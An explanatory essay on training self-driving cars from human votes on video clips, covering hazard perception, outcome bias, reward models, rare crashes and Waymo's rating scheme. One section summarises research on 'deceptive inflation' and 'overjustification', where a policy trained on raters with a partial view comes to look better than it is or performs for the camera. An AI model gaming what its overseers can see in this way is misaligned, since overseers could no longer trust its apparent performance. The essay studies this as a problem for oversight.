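All these tests therefore leave out the situation in the van clips. *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills*, a study of e-scooter riders, distinguishes hazards that happened from those that could have happened but did not, and its prediction test uses only the first kind. The other tests described here also gave people something to detect. If a film of the van stopped just before the car reached it, the best answer to "what happens next?" would be "nothing". If a child appears once in 10,000 passes, as assumed earlier, that answer is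 right 9,999 times, but someone judging collision risk has to consider the remaining case.

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, some people watching road videos predicted a single outcome from small cues, such as where a pedestrian's head was turned, while others prepared for anything that might happen. Preparing for anything is better suited to judging collision risk, but a test with one correct answer rewards predicting a single outcome.

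Test results probably also overstate how often raters notice hidden hazards. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that laboratory films contain far more hazards than real roads, so participants expect them. Raters who are asked only which of two drives is better don't have that reason to expect hazards.

### Recruiting raters

Requiring a minimum of driving experience, as Helou and colleagues did, should help, because licensed drivers with more practice notice more hazards of both kinds. *Self-explaining roads* describes an eye-tracking study in which all drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only experienced ones looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving. Even experienced raters may not consider the space behind a van, so a developer could use a screening test that includes clips in which nobody emerges and asks raters to mark where somebody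 could.

A modest increase in the share of raters who notice the hazard could change which clip wins. Suppose everyone who notices it votes for clip B, in which the car slows, and 20% of the others vote for B because they like gentle driving. If a quarter of raters notice the hazard, B gets 25% + 15% = 40% of the votes and loses. B wins if more than 37.5% of raters notice it.

### What the car could sense, what the clip shows and what happened later

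A fair judgement of the car's speed depends on what it could sense when it chose that speed. The clip may show the rater less than this, or more, and it may also show what happened afterwards. Each mismatch can produce a different mistake:

| What the rater sees | What the car could sense | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| View through the windscreen, with the van blocking the pavement | The same, or more if it has a sensor on the roof | Calling it hesitation when the car slows for someone outside the picture |
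| View from above, with empty space behind the van | Nothing behind the van | Calling it hesitation when the car slows for someone it could not rule out |
| View from above, with a child behind the van | Nothing behind the van | Blaming the car for ignoring a child it could not have known about |

In the last case, the rater may still vote for the safer clip. But if the algorithm records this vote as a preference for keeping away from that child, it learns a rule the car cannot follow, because the car cannot detect when a child is there and can only slow for vans that might hide one.

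An overhead map can mislead raters even when it shows only what a perception system detected, as the maps of Pohl and colleagues do. On such a map, an area the sensors could not reach looks the same as one they found empty. Shading the unreachable area would show raters the difference.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much judgments of risk depend on which moment people judge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a Waymo car passing a line of stopped vehicles near an elementary school at 17 mph. A nine-year-old got out of one of the stopped vehicles and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries.

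Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison starts when the child appeared and assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph at that moment.

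The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, also covers the car's approach. The agency set out to examine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children present. A car can approach too fast even if it then reacts faster than any human could. If a clip begins when the child steps out, raters can judge only the reaction, and knowing the outcome may bias that judgement too.

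### Learning from raters who see only part of the scene

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. Earlier analyses usually assumed that those people see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when they see only part of it.

In their model, the rater watches a clip, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares the average value of the possibilities:

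P(rater picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (E[G, given clip A] − E[G, given clip B])))

G is the true total reward, E is the average over the rater's belief, and β measures how consistently the rater chooses. The standard learning algorithm assumes the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each drive looked to the rater instead of how good it was.

Suppose a car has a roof sensor that can detect a child behind the van, but the clips show only the view through the windscreen. The true values are:

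| | Child behind the van | Nobody behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes fast | −10 | 0 |
| Car slows down | 0 | −1 |

A rater who thinks there is a 5% chance of a child values the fast pass at 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 and the slow one at 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. With β = 1, the fast pass gets 61% of the votes. The algorithm learns that passing fast is better, even when the sensor detects a child and the true value is −10. The rater would favour slowing only if they thought the chance of a child was above one in eleven.

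Lang and colleagues call this outcome deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, but the rater also overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy has a worse true result than the best policy but raters underestimate it less. For example, a car might swing towards oncoming traffic so that the camera shows the child it is slowing for. If the same events always produce the same clip, a policy that the votes rank best but that is not truly best must have at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that the votes do not favour.

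Knowing what raters believe does not always solve the problem. In the example, the votes depend only on the average value of the fast pass, which is 5% of its value with a child plus 95% of its value without one. Values of −10 and 0 give the same average as values of −29 and 1, so both pairs would produce the same votes. Clips that show the space behind the van would remove this ambiguity.

In four small tests with simulated raters, an algorithm that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best policy three times, while the standard algorithm never did. But the researchers gave the first algorithm the raters' exact beliefs, which a developer would not know.

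Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. They instead model what raters believe about a few features of the behaviour. Their example is a 2017 simulation in which people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows about this belief, the algorithm can attribute the raters' approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

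The ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs across all the clips cover the combinations of features that can occur. If no rater ever thinks about the space behind the van, the feature "someone could be there" is missing from all their beliefs. The condition then fails, and no correction can recover that feature's weight from their votes.

### How well the theory fits driving clips

Lang and colleagues assume that raters see only part of the scene, which fits clips filmed through the windscreen. They also assume that the system being trained observes everything. This is a reasonable approximation when the car has sensors whose data the clip leaves out, but not in the original van scene, where the car's sensors cannot detect what is behind the van either. A rater with a full overhead view can even have more information than the car.

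*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with systems that can observe only part of their surroundings. Suppose two cars approach identical vans on empty streets, but three seconds ago the first car's camera recorded a child walking behind its van. The cars' current images match, although the first car has far more reason to slow down. A reward model based only on the current image must score both situations the same, so it needs the history or a good estimate of what is hidden. Raters need the history too, and a clip that starts two seconds before the current image would leave the child out.

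The theory also bases a clip's score on what actually happened. If nobody steps out, the faster pass has the better result, and a rater with perfect information would vote for it. The system would have to learn the danger from other clips in which a child does step out, and it would have to encounter such children in training about as often as real cars do. A rater who votes for the slower pass because a child might have been there is judging risk, which the standard model does not represent separately.

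No published study appears to have asked raters to compare clips of automated cars driving past something that blocks the view, or tested whether raters vote differently when they see only what the car could sense. Research on planners for such scenes can be done without raters. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, reports how often a simulated car hit a pedestrian and how close it came when it didn't.

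The closest recent evidence comes from a pedestrian study, *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), in which people crossed a road in virtual reality in front of various vehicles. They felt more at risk near autonomous trucks and crossed more cautiously, but the trucks also made it harder for them to recognise vehicles hidden in the far lane. People can evidently be wary of a large vehicle and still overlook what it hides. However, these participants were judging their own safety, which may have made them more careful than people comparing two clips.

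Luo and colleagues' paired scenes would suit a direct test. Researchers could pair a fast and a slow pass of the same parked vehicle and end both clips before anyone could emerge from behind it. One group of raters would see the view through the windscreen, another a complete overhead view, and a third an overhead view with the car's blind area shaded. If the third group voted for the slow pass much more often than the second when nobody was behind the vehicle, votes on the usual unshaded overhead clips would be training cars to ignore their blind areas.

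## Judging how a clip ended and judging the risk that was taken

Even a rater who notices every hazard has to decide how much the ending of a clip should count. Suppose a car is following a slow lorry on a two-lane road. Overtaking gains 5 points for the time saved, a crash costs 1,000 points, and 1% of attempts end in a crash. Waiting behind the lorry scores 0. In 99 clips out of 100, the car passes the lorry and returns to its lane, so the clip shows a gain of 5 points. But the expected value of overtaking is negative:

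0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05 points

A rater who judges how the clip ended will usually vote for overtaking, while one who judges the risk that was taken will vote for waiting, whatever the clip shows.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is irrelevant to how good the decision was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. The students knew the 8% risk in both versions, so they could learn nothing more from the result about whether operating was sensible.

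In another experiment, 40 people judged choices between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated taking the gamble 7.5 on average when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated taking the certain $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). A comparison query also shows how the alternative turned out, so a successful overtake in one clip could make waiting look worse in the other.

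People can show this bias even when they believe outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that ended well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations. Telling raters to ignore the ending may therefore not remove the bias.

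### Near misses treated as successes

If people judge decisions by their results, they may treat a near miss as a success. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the ratings after a failure.

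In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures but told only some about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily reduced their estimate of the probability of failure. A rater might likewise give a sensible estimate of the crash probability when asked, but still vote for the car that took a risk and avoided a crash.

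The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later study in which Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate subsequent danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

In the research on filmed traffic conflicts, people recognised near misses as dangerous. That appears to conflict with Dillon and Tinsley's result, but the traffic researchers asked about danger, while Dillon and Tinsley asked people to evaluate a manager. A developer who asks which clip shows better driving is also asking for an evaluation, so a rater could find an overtake alarming and still give the car credit for completing it.

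### From written scenarios to driving clips

Most of this evidence comes from short written scenarios. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite scenario studies on space missions and other subjects. They also cite field data from 1978, which suggest that people who escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. None of these studies asked people to compare driving clips.

In *The Blame Game*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues used text and pictures to describe six driving emergencies to 206 people in the UK. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. It either narrowly misses the child, hits a parked car without injuring anyone, or hits a parked car and slightly injures its passenger. Across the six emergencies, participants assigned the least blame after near misses and the most after crashes with injuries. Their trust in the driver or automated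 system to drive safely in future followed the opposite pattern.

The trust ratings matter most here, because blame can reasonably depend on the harm done. But the study had no uneventful drives for comparison, so it cannot show that people treat a near miss as a success. Participants also saw all three endings of each emergency, which may have encouraged them to give different ratings.

In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found a related effect on attitudes to automated cars in general. Participants read about vehicles that crossed the centre line for reasons such as passing a cyclist. Their acceptance of automated cars could then rise or fall, depending on how the manoeuvres ended.

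Raters have more reason to consider how a driving clip ended than participants in these experiments had to consider outcomes. Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities, but someone watching a car overtake doesn't know the chance of a crash. A crash is much stronger evidence about that chance than a safe ending is. Suppose a rater thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After a crash, the probability that the higher figure is right should rise from 50% to 91%, but after a safe ending it should fall only to 49.8%.

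Clips show motion, which can change how predictable a crash seems. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. According to *The Propensity Effect*, this bias was more than twice as large when people watched computer animations of traffic accidents as when they read descriptions with diagrams. But for moments shortly before the accident, the animations reversed the bias, and people who did not know the outcome thought an accident more likely than people who did.

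In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, Calvillo and Gomes (2010) asked some people to stop an animation once they were certain a crash would occur. Others watched it to the end first, then stopped it where they thought a new viewer would be certain. The second group stopped closer to the crash. People who find a crash more predictable should stop the animation earlier, so this result looks more like a reversal of hindsight bias, although Calvillo and Gomes call it hindsight bias.

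A developer could hide the outcome by ending each clip before the car returns to its lane. The reversal suggests that the exact stopping point matters, because raters may overestimate the danger if the clip stops just before a close pass. To measure outcome bias directly, researchers could show one group the whole overtake and another group only its beginning. Both groups would compare what they saw with the same waiting clip.

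### Three models of what a rater judges

Preference models make different assumptions about the ending. The three described here can all use the same logistic formula as before, but they differ in S, the score they assume the rater gives each clip.

The most common model adds up the rewards in the clip. If r₁ is the reward in the first step and rₙ the reward in the last, the score is:

S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

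*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a weakness of this model with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the impact. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no penalty, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

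Knox and colleagues propose a model based on regret, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available:

S = −(regret₁ + regret₂ + … + regretₙ)

regret of action a in situation s = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the expected total reward if the car drives as well as possible from situation s. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if it first takes action a and then drives as well as possible. The best action therefore has a regret of zero, even if it happens to end badly.

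They also give a simpler formula for settings without chance events:

regret of a clip = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

This formula handles the wall correctly, because a car about to crash is in a very bad situation at the end of the clip. But it doesn't work for overtaking, where the outcome depends partly on luck. If the situations before and after a successful overtake are both worth 0, the formula gives a regret of 0 − (5 + 0) = −5, so the lucky overtake looks better than the best decision.

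Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question another assumption of the regret model, that the car will drive as well as possible afterwards. In their example, a short route runs along a cliff edge and a longer one stays well away from it. The short route is better for a perfect driver, but a car that steers imprecisely may fall off. They therefore replace the best possible driving with what the rater believes the car can do:

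S = sum over all steps of [Q_belief(s, a) − V_belief(s)]

V_belief and Q_belief are defined like V* and Q*, except that the car afterwards drives the way the rater expects. The full formulas also include a number for how consistently raters choose and a discount for later rewards. The overtaking example below sets both to 1.

### The overtaking example under each model

If each clip contains one decision and both clips start from the same situation, the V terms cancel, so the regret and belief models depend only on the difference in expected value between overtaking and waiting.

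For the regret model, the source of the 1% crash risk also matters. If the risk comes from traffic that no driver could anticipate, overtaking has an expected value of −5.05 even for the best possible driver. But if most of it comes from the car's own poor decisions alongside the lorry, the best possible driver might crash in only 0.1% of attempts. The expected value of overtaking would then be 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = about 4 points for that driver, but still −5.05 for this car.

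| Model and assumption | Overtaking minus waiting | Predicted votes for overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards, overtaking ends well | +5 | 99.3% |
| Sum of rewards, overtaking ends in a crash | −1,000 | almost 0% |
| Regret, best driver crashes in 1% of attempts | −5.05 | 0.6% |
| Regret, best driver crashes in 0.1% of attempts | +4.0 | 98.2% |
| Belief, rater thinks this car crashes in 1% of attempts | −5.05 | 0.6% |
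| Belief, rater thinks this car crashes in 0.1% of attempts | +4.0 | 98.2% |

Under the belief model, the vote depends on whether the rater thinks the chance of a crash is above or below about one in 200. A rater can understand that a safe ending may have been luck and still vote for a dangerous overtake because they trust the car too much.

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on people's choices in a simple delivery game, and the regret model predicted those choices better. But the game involved no chance, so the test does not show whether people can disregard a lucky ending. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or how a question is presented can influence which they judge.

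### What a learner infers from the wrong model

Suppose raters judge the risk correctly, but the learning algorithm assumes that they add up the rewards in the clip. Almost everyone votes against the successful overtake, so the algorithm estimates that it earned about 5 points less than waiting, when it actually earned 5 more. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses this mistake, in which the algorithm learns the advantage of each action, which is its regret with the sign reversed, but treats it as a reward.

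They prove that this error does not harm the best policy if the algorithm has learned the advantages exactly, so the car in the example would still wait. But the learned number combines the value of time, the cost of a crash and the chance of a crash on this road. On a clear, straight road where only one overtake in 10,000 ends in a crash, overtaking would be worth about 4.9 points. A car that applied its learned score of −5 there would wait unnecessarily.

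Small errors in the learned advantages can also cause trouble. The best action should have an advantage of exactly 0. If the algorithm gives it 0.1, a car could collect this bonus repeatedly by circling a roundabout and never finish its journey. Votes on clips of equal length do not reveal the error under the sum-of-rewards model, because adding 0.1 to every step raises both clips' scores by the same amount. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing each action directly from the advantages, which is simpler and avoids this problem.

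The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Here raters judge only the ending, but the algorithm treats their votes as judgments of the decision. If crashes appear in the clips as often as they happen, about 98% of the votes favour overtaking, so the algorithm ranks it as the better choice. Yet 1,000 overtakes would, on average, gain 4,950 points and lose 10,000 in ten crashes.

Matching the algorithm to raters who judge endings does not fully solve the problem. The algorithm could learn that successful overtakes are good and crashes are bad, then use a realistic simulator to work out how often each happens. But it also needs a measure of how bad a crash is. With a crash penalty of 400 points, overtaking would be worth about 1 point on average, while with a penalty of 1,000 it is worth −5.05. The sum-of-rewards model predicts an almost unanimous vote against the crash in both cases, so the algorithm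 could not infer the right penalty from the votes.

Knox and colleagues prove a version of this point for raters who never make mistakes. In their example, the choice is between a certain 0 points and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, raters who judge only outcomes rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so no number of their votes can show whether the gamble is worth taking.

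A different error occurs when raters misjudge the car's abilities. If they think it crashes in 0.1% of overtakes when it crashes in 1%, training on their votes will lead it to overtake. If they overestimate the crash rate, the car will wait behind lorries it could pass safely.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated such mismatches on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. Their program moved at random for a fixed share of its steps, and simulated raters assumed either the correct share or a wrong one. Accurate beliefs helped a little when the program moved at random more often. With half the moves random, the average score was −7.36 when raters had accurate beliefs and −8.45 when they assumed perfect control. With 30% random moves, the scores were −3.70 and −4.07. But with 10% random moves, assuming perfect control worked better, with a score of 3.11 compared with 1.47 for accurate beliefs.

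### Priming raters with a safe or a crashing car

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about a car change how people vote on its driving. They recorded clips in CARLA, a driving simulator, and randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups first watched a video of the car, a kind of prior exposure called priming. One group saw it obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car, and the other saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third group saw no video.

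Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, shown side by side. All the driving was legal, and both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same amount of time. One car saved time with a maneuver that could lead to an accident or a traffic violation if done badly, and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow vehicle and had almost reached the end of a bridge when the clip ended, while the other stayed behind the slow vehicle and was still near the start of the bridge.

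For each pair, participants said which clip they preferred and how strongly, how confident they were, and why. The researchers told them their answers would help improve a self-driving car. The researchers hoped this would make participants think about both what they saw on the screen and how a car that learned from the clips might behave.

The study began with 259 participants. To check their attention, the researchers included two extra pairs of clips that showed normal driving next to a car that hit a guardrail or ran a red light. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer the normal driving and say they were extremely confident. After this and other quality checks, 146 remained: 46 who had seen the safe video, 50 who had seen the crashing car and 50 who had seen neither. The researchers randomly removed four people from each of the larger groups to make the groups equal, which left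 138.

They then averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashing car preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015 after a correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video (p = 0.229 for the crashing-car group and p = 0.847 for the safe-car group).

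Cliff's delta, a measure of how much two groups overlap, was 0.31 for the two primed groups. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that a random person from the crashing-car group gave a more cautious average than a random person from the other group about 66% of the time. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect.

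All groups compared clips from the same set, so the rewards visible in the clips cannot explain the difference. This supports the idea that raters also consider what a car might do outside the clip. But the study had no measure of collision risk, so it cannot show whether the more cautious group judged the risk better. It also didn't test outcome bias, because none of the main pairs showed a manoeuvre going wrong.

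The crash video may also have reminded people of accidents in general, without changing what they believed about this car. To check, the researchers asked which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4, an AI language model, rate the safety concerns in the answers. The ratings were lower in the crashing-car group. But someone who has just watched a crash is likely to mention safety whether they are thinking about this car or driving in general, so this check only partly settles the question.

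### The effect of keeping only confident answers

Dandekar and colleagues kept only the most confident answers because, in their experience, low confidence in online studies often means that people are rushing or not paying attention. That concern is reasonable when each question requires watching two videos. But a careful rater may also be unsure whether saving ten seconds is worth a small risk, and the filter removes those answers too, even though these pairs were designed to measure that tradeoff.

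The priming videos could also have changed how confident people felt. People who had just seen the car crash might be certain they preferred caution even in close cases, while people who had seen it drive well might be certain only when the faster clip looked clearly safe. The filter would then keep answers about different kinds of pairs in the two groups. This selection could account for part of the measured difference, but it could also hide part of a real effect.

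The researchers argue that their statistical tests were conservative and that less strict ones would probably strengthen the result. This does not resolve the concern about the filter, because even a strict test can compare biased selections of answers. Repeating the analysis with all the answers from the 146 participants would show how much the result depends on confidence. It would also be closer to ordinary reward learning, in which developers often use uncertain votes too.

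### Showing raters how the car drives

Dandekar and colleagues suggest two ways to give raters more accurate beliefs. Developers can tell them about the car's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle. They can also alternate between training the car and collecting votes, and show raters examples of its current driving before each new round of voting. Making these examples takes little extra work, since the developer only has to run the current system and record it.

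The examples have to be representative. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate raters, for instance by hiding the car's failures so that raters vote for bolder driving. The researchers recommend sampling from everything the current system does, including the bad drives.

But representative clips can mislead raters too, because a small sample of overtakes with a 1% crash rate will usually contain no crash. If raters treat a few safe endings as proof of skill, these clips could increase their trust in a dangerous car. Adding crash clips would show raters how the car can fail, but could make failures seem more common than they are. If enough test data exist, a developer could instead combine representative clips with a written estimate of how often the car crashes in similar situations.

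The car that raters watch may also drive differently from the one their votes produce. If its steering improves during training, raters who have just seen it wobble may ask for more caution than it will later need. Regular updates reduce this problem, but votes from earlier rounds still reflect what raters believed about an older version of the car.

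## Why clips rarely show rare hazards, and what happens when such scenes are selected

A small sample of a car's drives will usually contain none of its rare crashes. If a manoeuvre ends in a crash with probability p, the chance that n independent clips include at least one crash is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer needs about 3 ÷ p clips to raise that chance to 95%, which is 30,000 clips if one attempt in 10,000 ends in a crash and 3,000,000 if one in a million does. At five seconds per clip, watching them without a break would take 42 hours in the first case and almost six months in the second.

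Ordinary driving is closer to the second case. US drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, yet figures in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* imply that they drive very roughly 75,000 km per police-reported crash. A five-second clip at 50 km/h covers 69 metres, so even these drivers would produce about a million clips for every reported crash.

Raters usually watch too few clips to see a rare crash. Each participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study compared 150 pairs of clips. If those 300 clips had shown ordinary examples of a manoeuvre that ends in a crash once in 10,000 attempts, about 3% of participants would have seen a crash.

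Comparing two ways of driving takes even more clips. Suppose a bold style crashes once in 10,000 passes and a cautious style once in 20,000. In 100,000 clips of each, a developer would expect ten crashes from the bold style and five from the cautious one. The cautious style would still have about a 12% chance of crashing at least as many times as the bold one.

### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

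Every driving reward function implies some acceptable number of crashes, even if nobody chose that number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues work it out by comparing three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway there, and in the third it stays parked. The indifference point is the mix of successful drives and crashes that has the same average score as staying parked:

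score(parked) = s × score(success) + (1 − s) × score(crash)

Here s is the share of drives that succeed. A second formula converts it into a distance:

km per crash = (s ÷ (1 − s) + 0.5) × length of the trip in km

The term s ÷ (1 − s) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and 0.5 is the half trip that the car completes before crashing.

In their example, a crash scores −10, staying parked scores −5 and a successful 1 km trip scores 10. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the success rate, s, is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. The car then drives an average of 0.83 km per crash, made up of 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the trip that crashes. At any lower crash rate, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked.

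The researchers applied the test to nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing video game. Seven scored the drive that ended in a crash higher than staying parked, so driving would score higher at any crash rate. The other two had indifference points of 0.11 and 1.02 km per crash. Even the stricter one would rate driving at least as highly as staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. The researchers had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, but plausible errors in these would not explain such a large difference.

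A practical reason for low crash penalties is that a car that still drives badly may learn not to move at all if the penalty is high. Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

That true value can be very large. To move the indifference point in their example from 0.83 km to 75,000 km, a developer would have to lower the crash score from −10 to about −1.1 million. As with the crash penalty in the overtaking example, the developer cannot learn this number from votes on clips, because almost every rater would prefer a parked car to a crash whether the crash scored −20 or −1.1 million.

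To set the number, raters would need to choose between staying at home and riding in a car that crashes once every 75,000 km. No single clip can show that crash rate, so the developer would have to state it in words, and raters would then be judging a statistic instead of what they saw.

Governments put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests using this value in a reward function measured in money. In the first van example, slowing down caused 7.5 hours of delay for every crash it prevented. If an hour is worth $20, that delay costs $150. Even if only one such crash in 100 killed the child, preventing each crash would be worth $116,000 in avoided deaths alone.

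A developer who has learned a reward function from votes can still calculate its indifference point and compare it with human crash rates. This could expose a function under which a crash every few kilometres is acceptable, though it would not show that the function is right.

### Choosing rare scenes on purpose

A developer can search driving records for rare events instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose that dangerous scenes make up 0.03% of driving, that one pass in 100 through such a scene ends in a crash, and that crashes happen nowhere else. The overall crash rate is then three in a million. A 95% chance of seeing at least one crash requires about a million ordinary clips, but only about 300 clips of dangerous scenes.

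Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which Xu and colleagues described in October 2025, uses this kind of selection. It contains 4,021 segments of long-tail scenes, which are traffic situations that hardly appear in ordinary driving data. The recordings come from both automated and manual driving. They include cyclists losing control, animals and debris on the road, vehicles cutting in, and pedestrians obscured from view.

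Waymo found the scenes by combining hand-written rules with AI models that process images and text. In a test on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of the results, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

People have a clear advantage over formulas in judging such scenes. A formula based on time to collision needs the position and movement of every obstacle, which Xu and colleagues point out are hard to measure for a flock of birds. Formulas also tend to penalise a car for leaving the road even when it does so to avoid a crash, whereas a person can recognise that the manoeuvre was sensible.

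But selecting scenes hides how often a hazard occurs. A rater who sees 20 scenes in which a pedestrian runs into the road cannot tell whether this happens once in 1,000 drives or once in a million, and that frequency affects how much a car should slow down in advance. A developer can correct for this only by recording how common each type of scene is and weighting the ratings by that frequency.

How Waymo picks the moment to judge also limits what raters can teach. Labellers look for the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible and choose one where the recorded car has already begun to respond. All the trajectories raters compare start from that moment, so in the van scene raters could reward a better reaction to the child but not a slower approach. A drive past the van in which nobody stepped out would probably not enter the dataset.

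### Rating a path against a recorded future

For each critical moment, a computer model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, each five seconds long. Software groups them by decisions such as speed and lane changes, then gives trained raters a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three and score each from 0 to 10. At least one of the three must be a good way to drive, and the best one in every scene scored at least 6, the minimum for a trajectory to count as safe and feasible.

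The raters have much more information than people who watch two short clips. A visualisation tool shows them camera images, the map and labels for all road users, with the possible trajectories drawn in. This should help with cyclists who appear small and distances that are hard to judge, both of which caused problems in other studies.

Raters can skip ahead in the recording to see what the other road users did next, information the car did not have when it had to act. A rater who knows that a cyclist stayed upright may judge an early swerve excessive, which is a form of outcome bias.

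The other road users repeat their recorded movements whichever trajectory the rater is judging. If a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the recorded car kept going, the pedestrian still waits when a trajectory stops the car. The stop then looks pointless, although a real pedestrian would probably have crossed. A trajectory can also look too dangerous because other road users don't react to it. If the recorded car braked and another driver pulled into the gap, a trajectory that keeps the car's speed will appear to hit that driver, who might have waited.

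This kind of test is called open-loop, because the car's actions do not change what happens next. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that simulating the camera images realistically would have needed too much computing power. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), reports that open-loop scores often do not match scores from closed-loop tests, which use simulations that respond to the car. One reason it lists is that other road users do not react to the car in open-loop tests.

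### What each fault costs

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. The raters then take off points under five criteria:

| Criterion | What raters look for | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality | Breaches of traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Late responses to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly conservative braking | 1 |
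| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes and overreactions | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory has several faults at once.

A trajectory with one safety fault scores 8 before any extra deduction, as does one that brakes unnecessarily once and hesitates once. A near miss and a collision also carry the same standard deduction, although a collision will often involve a late reaction or a legal breach too. Many of the third-ranked trajectories scored below 6, so the raters evidently found several faults in them or used their discretion.

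Suppose raters call braking needless whenever the hazard doesn't materialize in the recording. Under these deductions, braking loses 1 point if nothing happens, while failing to brake loses 2 points if something does. Braking therefore scores higher on average only if the hazard is real more than one time in three. If raters also deduct 2 points for a late reaction, the threshold falls to one time in five. In the van scene, where a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, a car trained on such scores would never slow down in advance.

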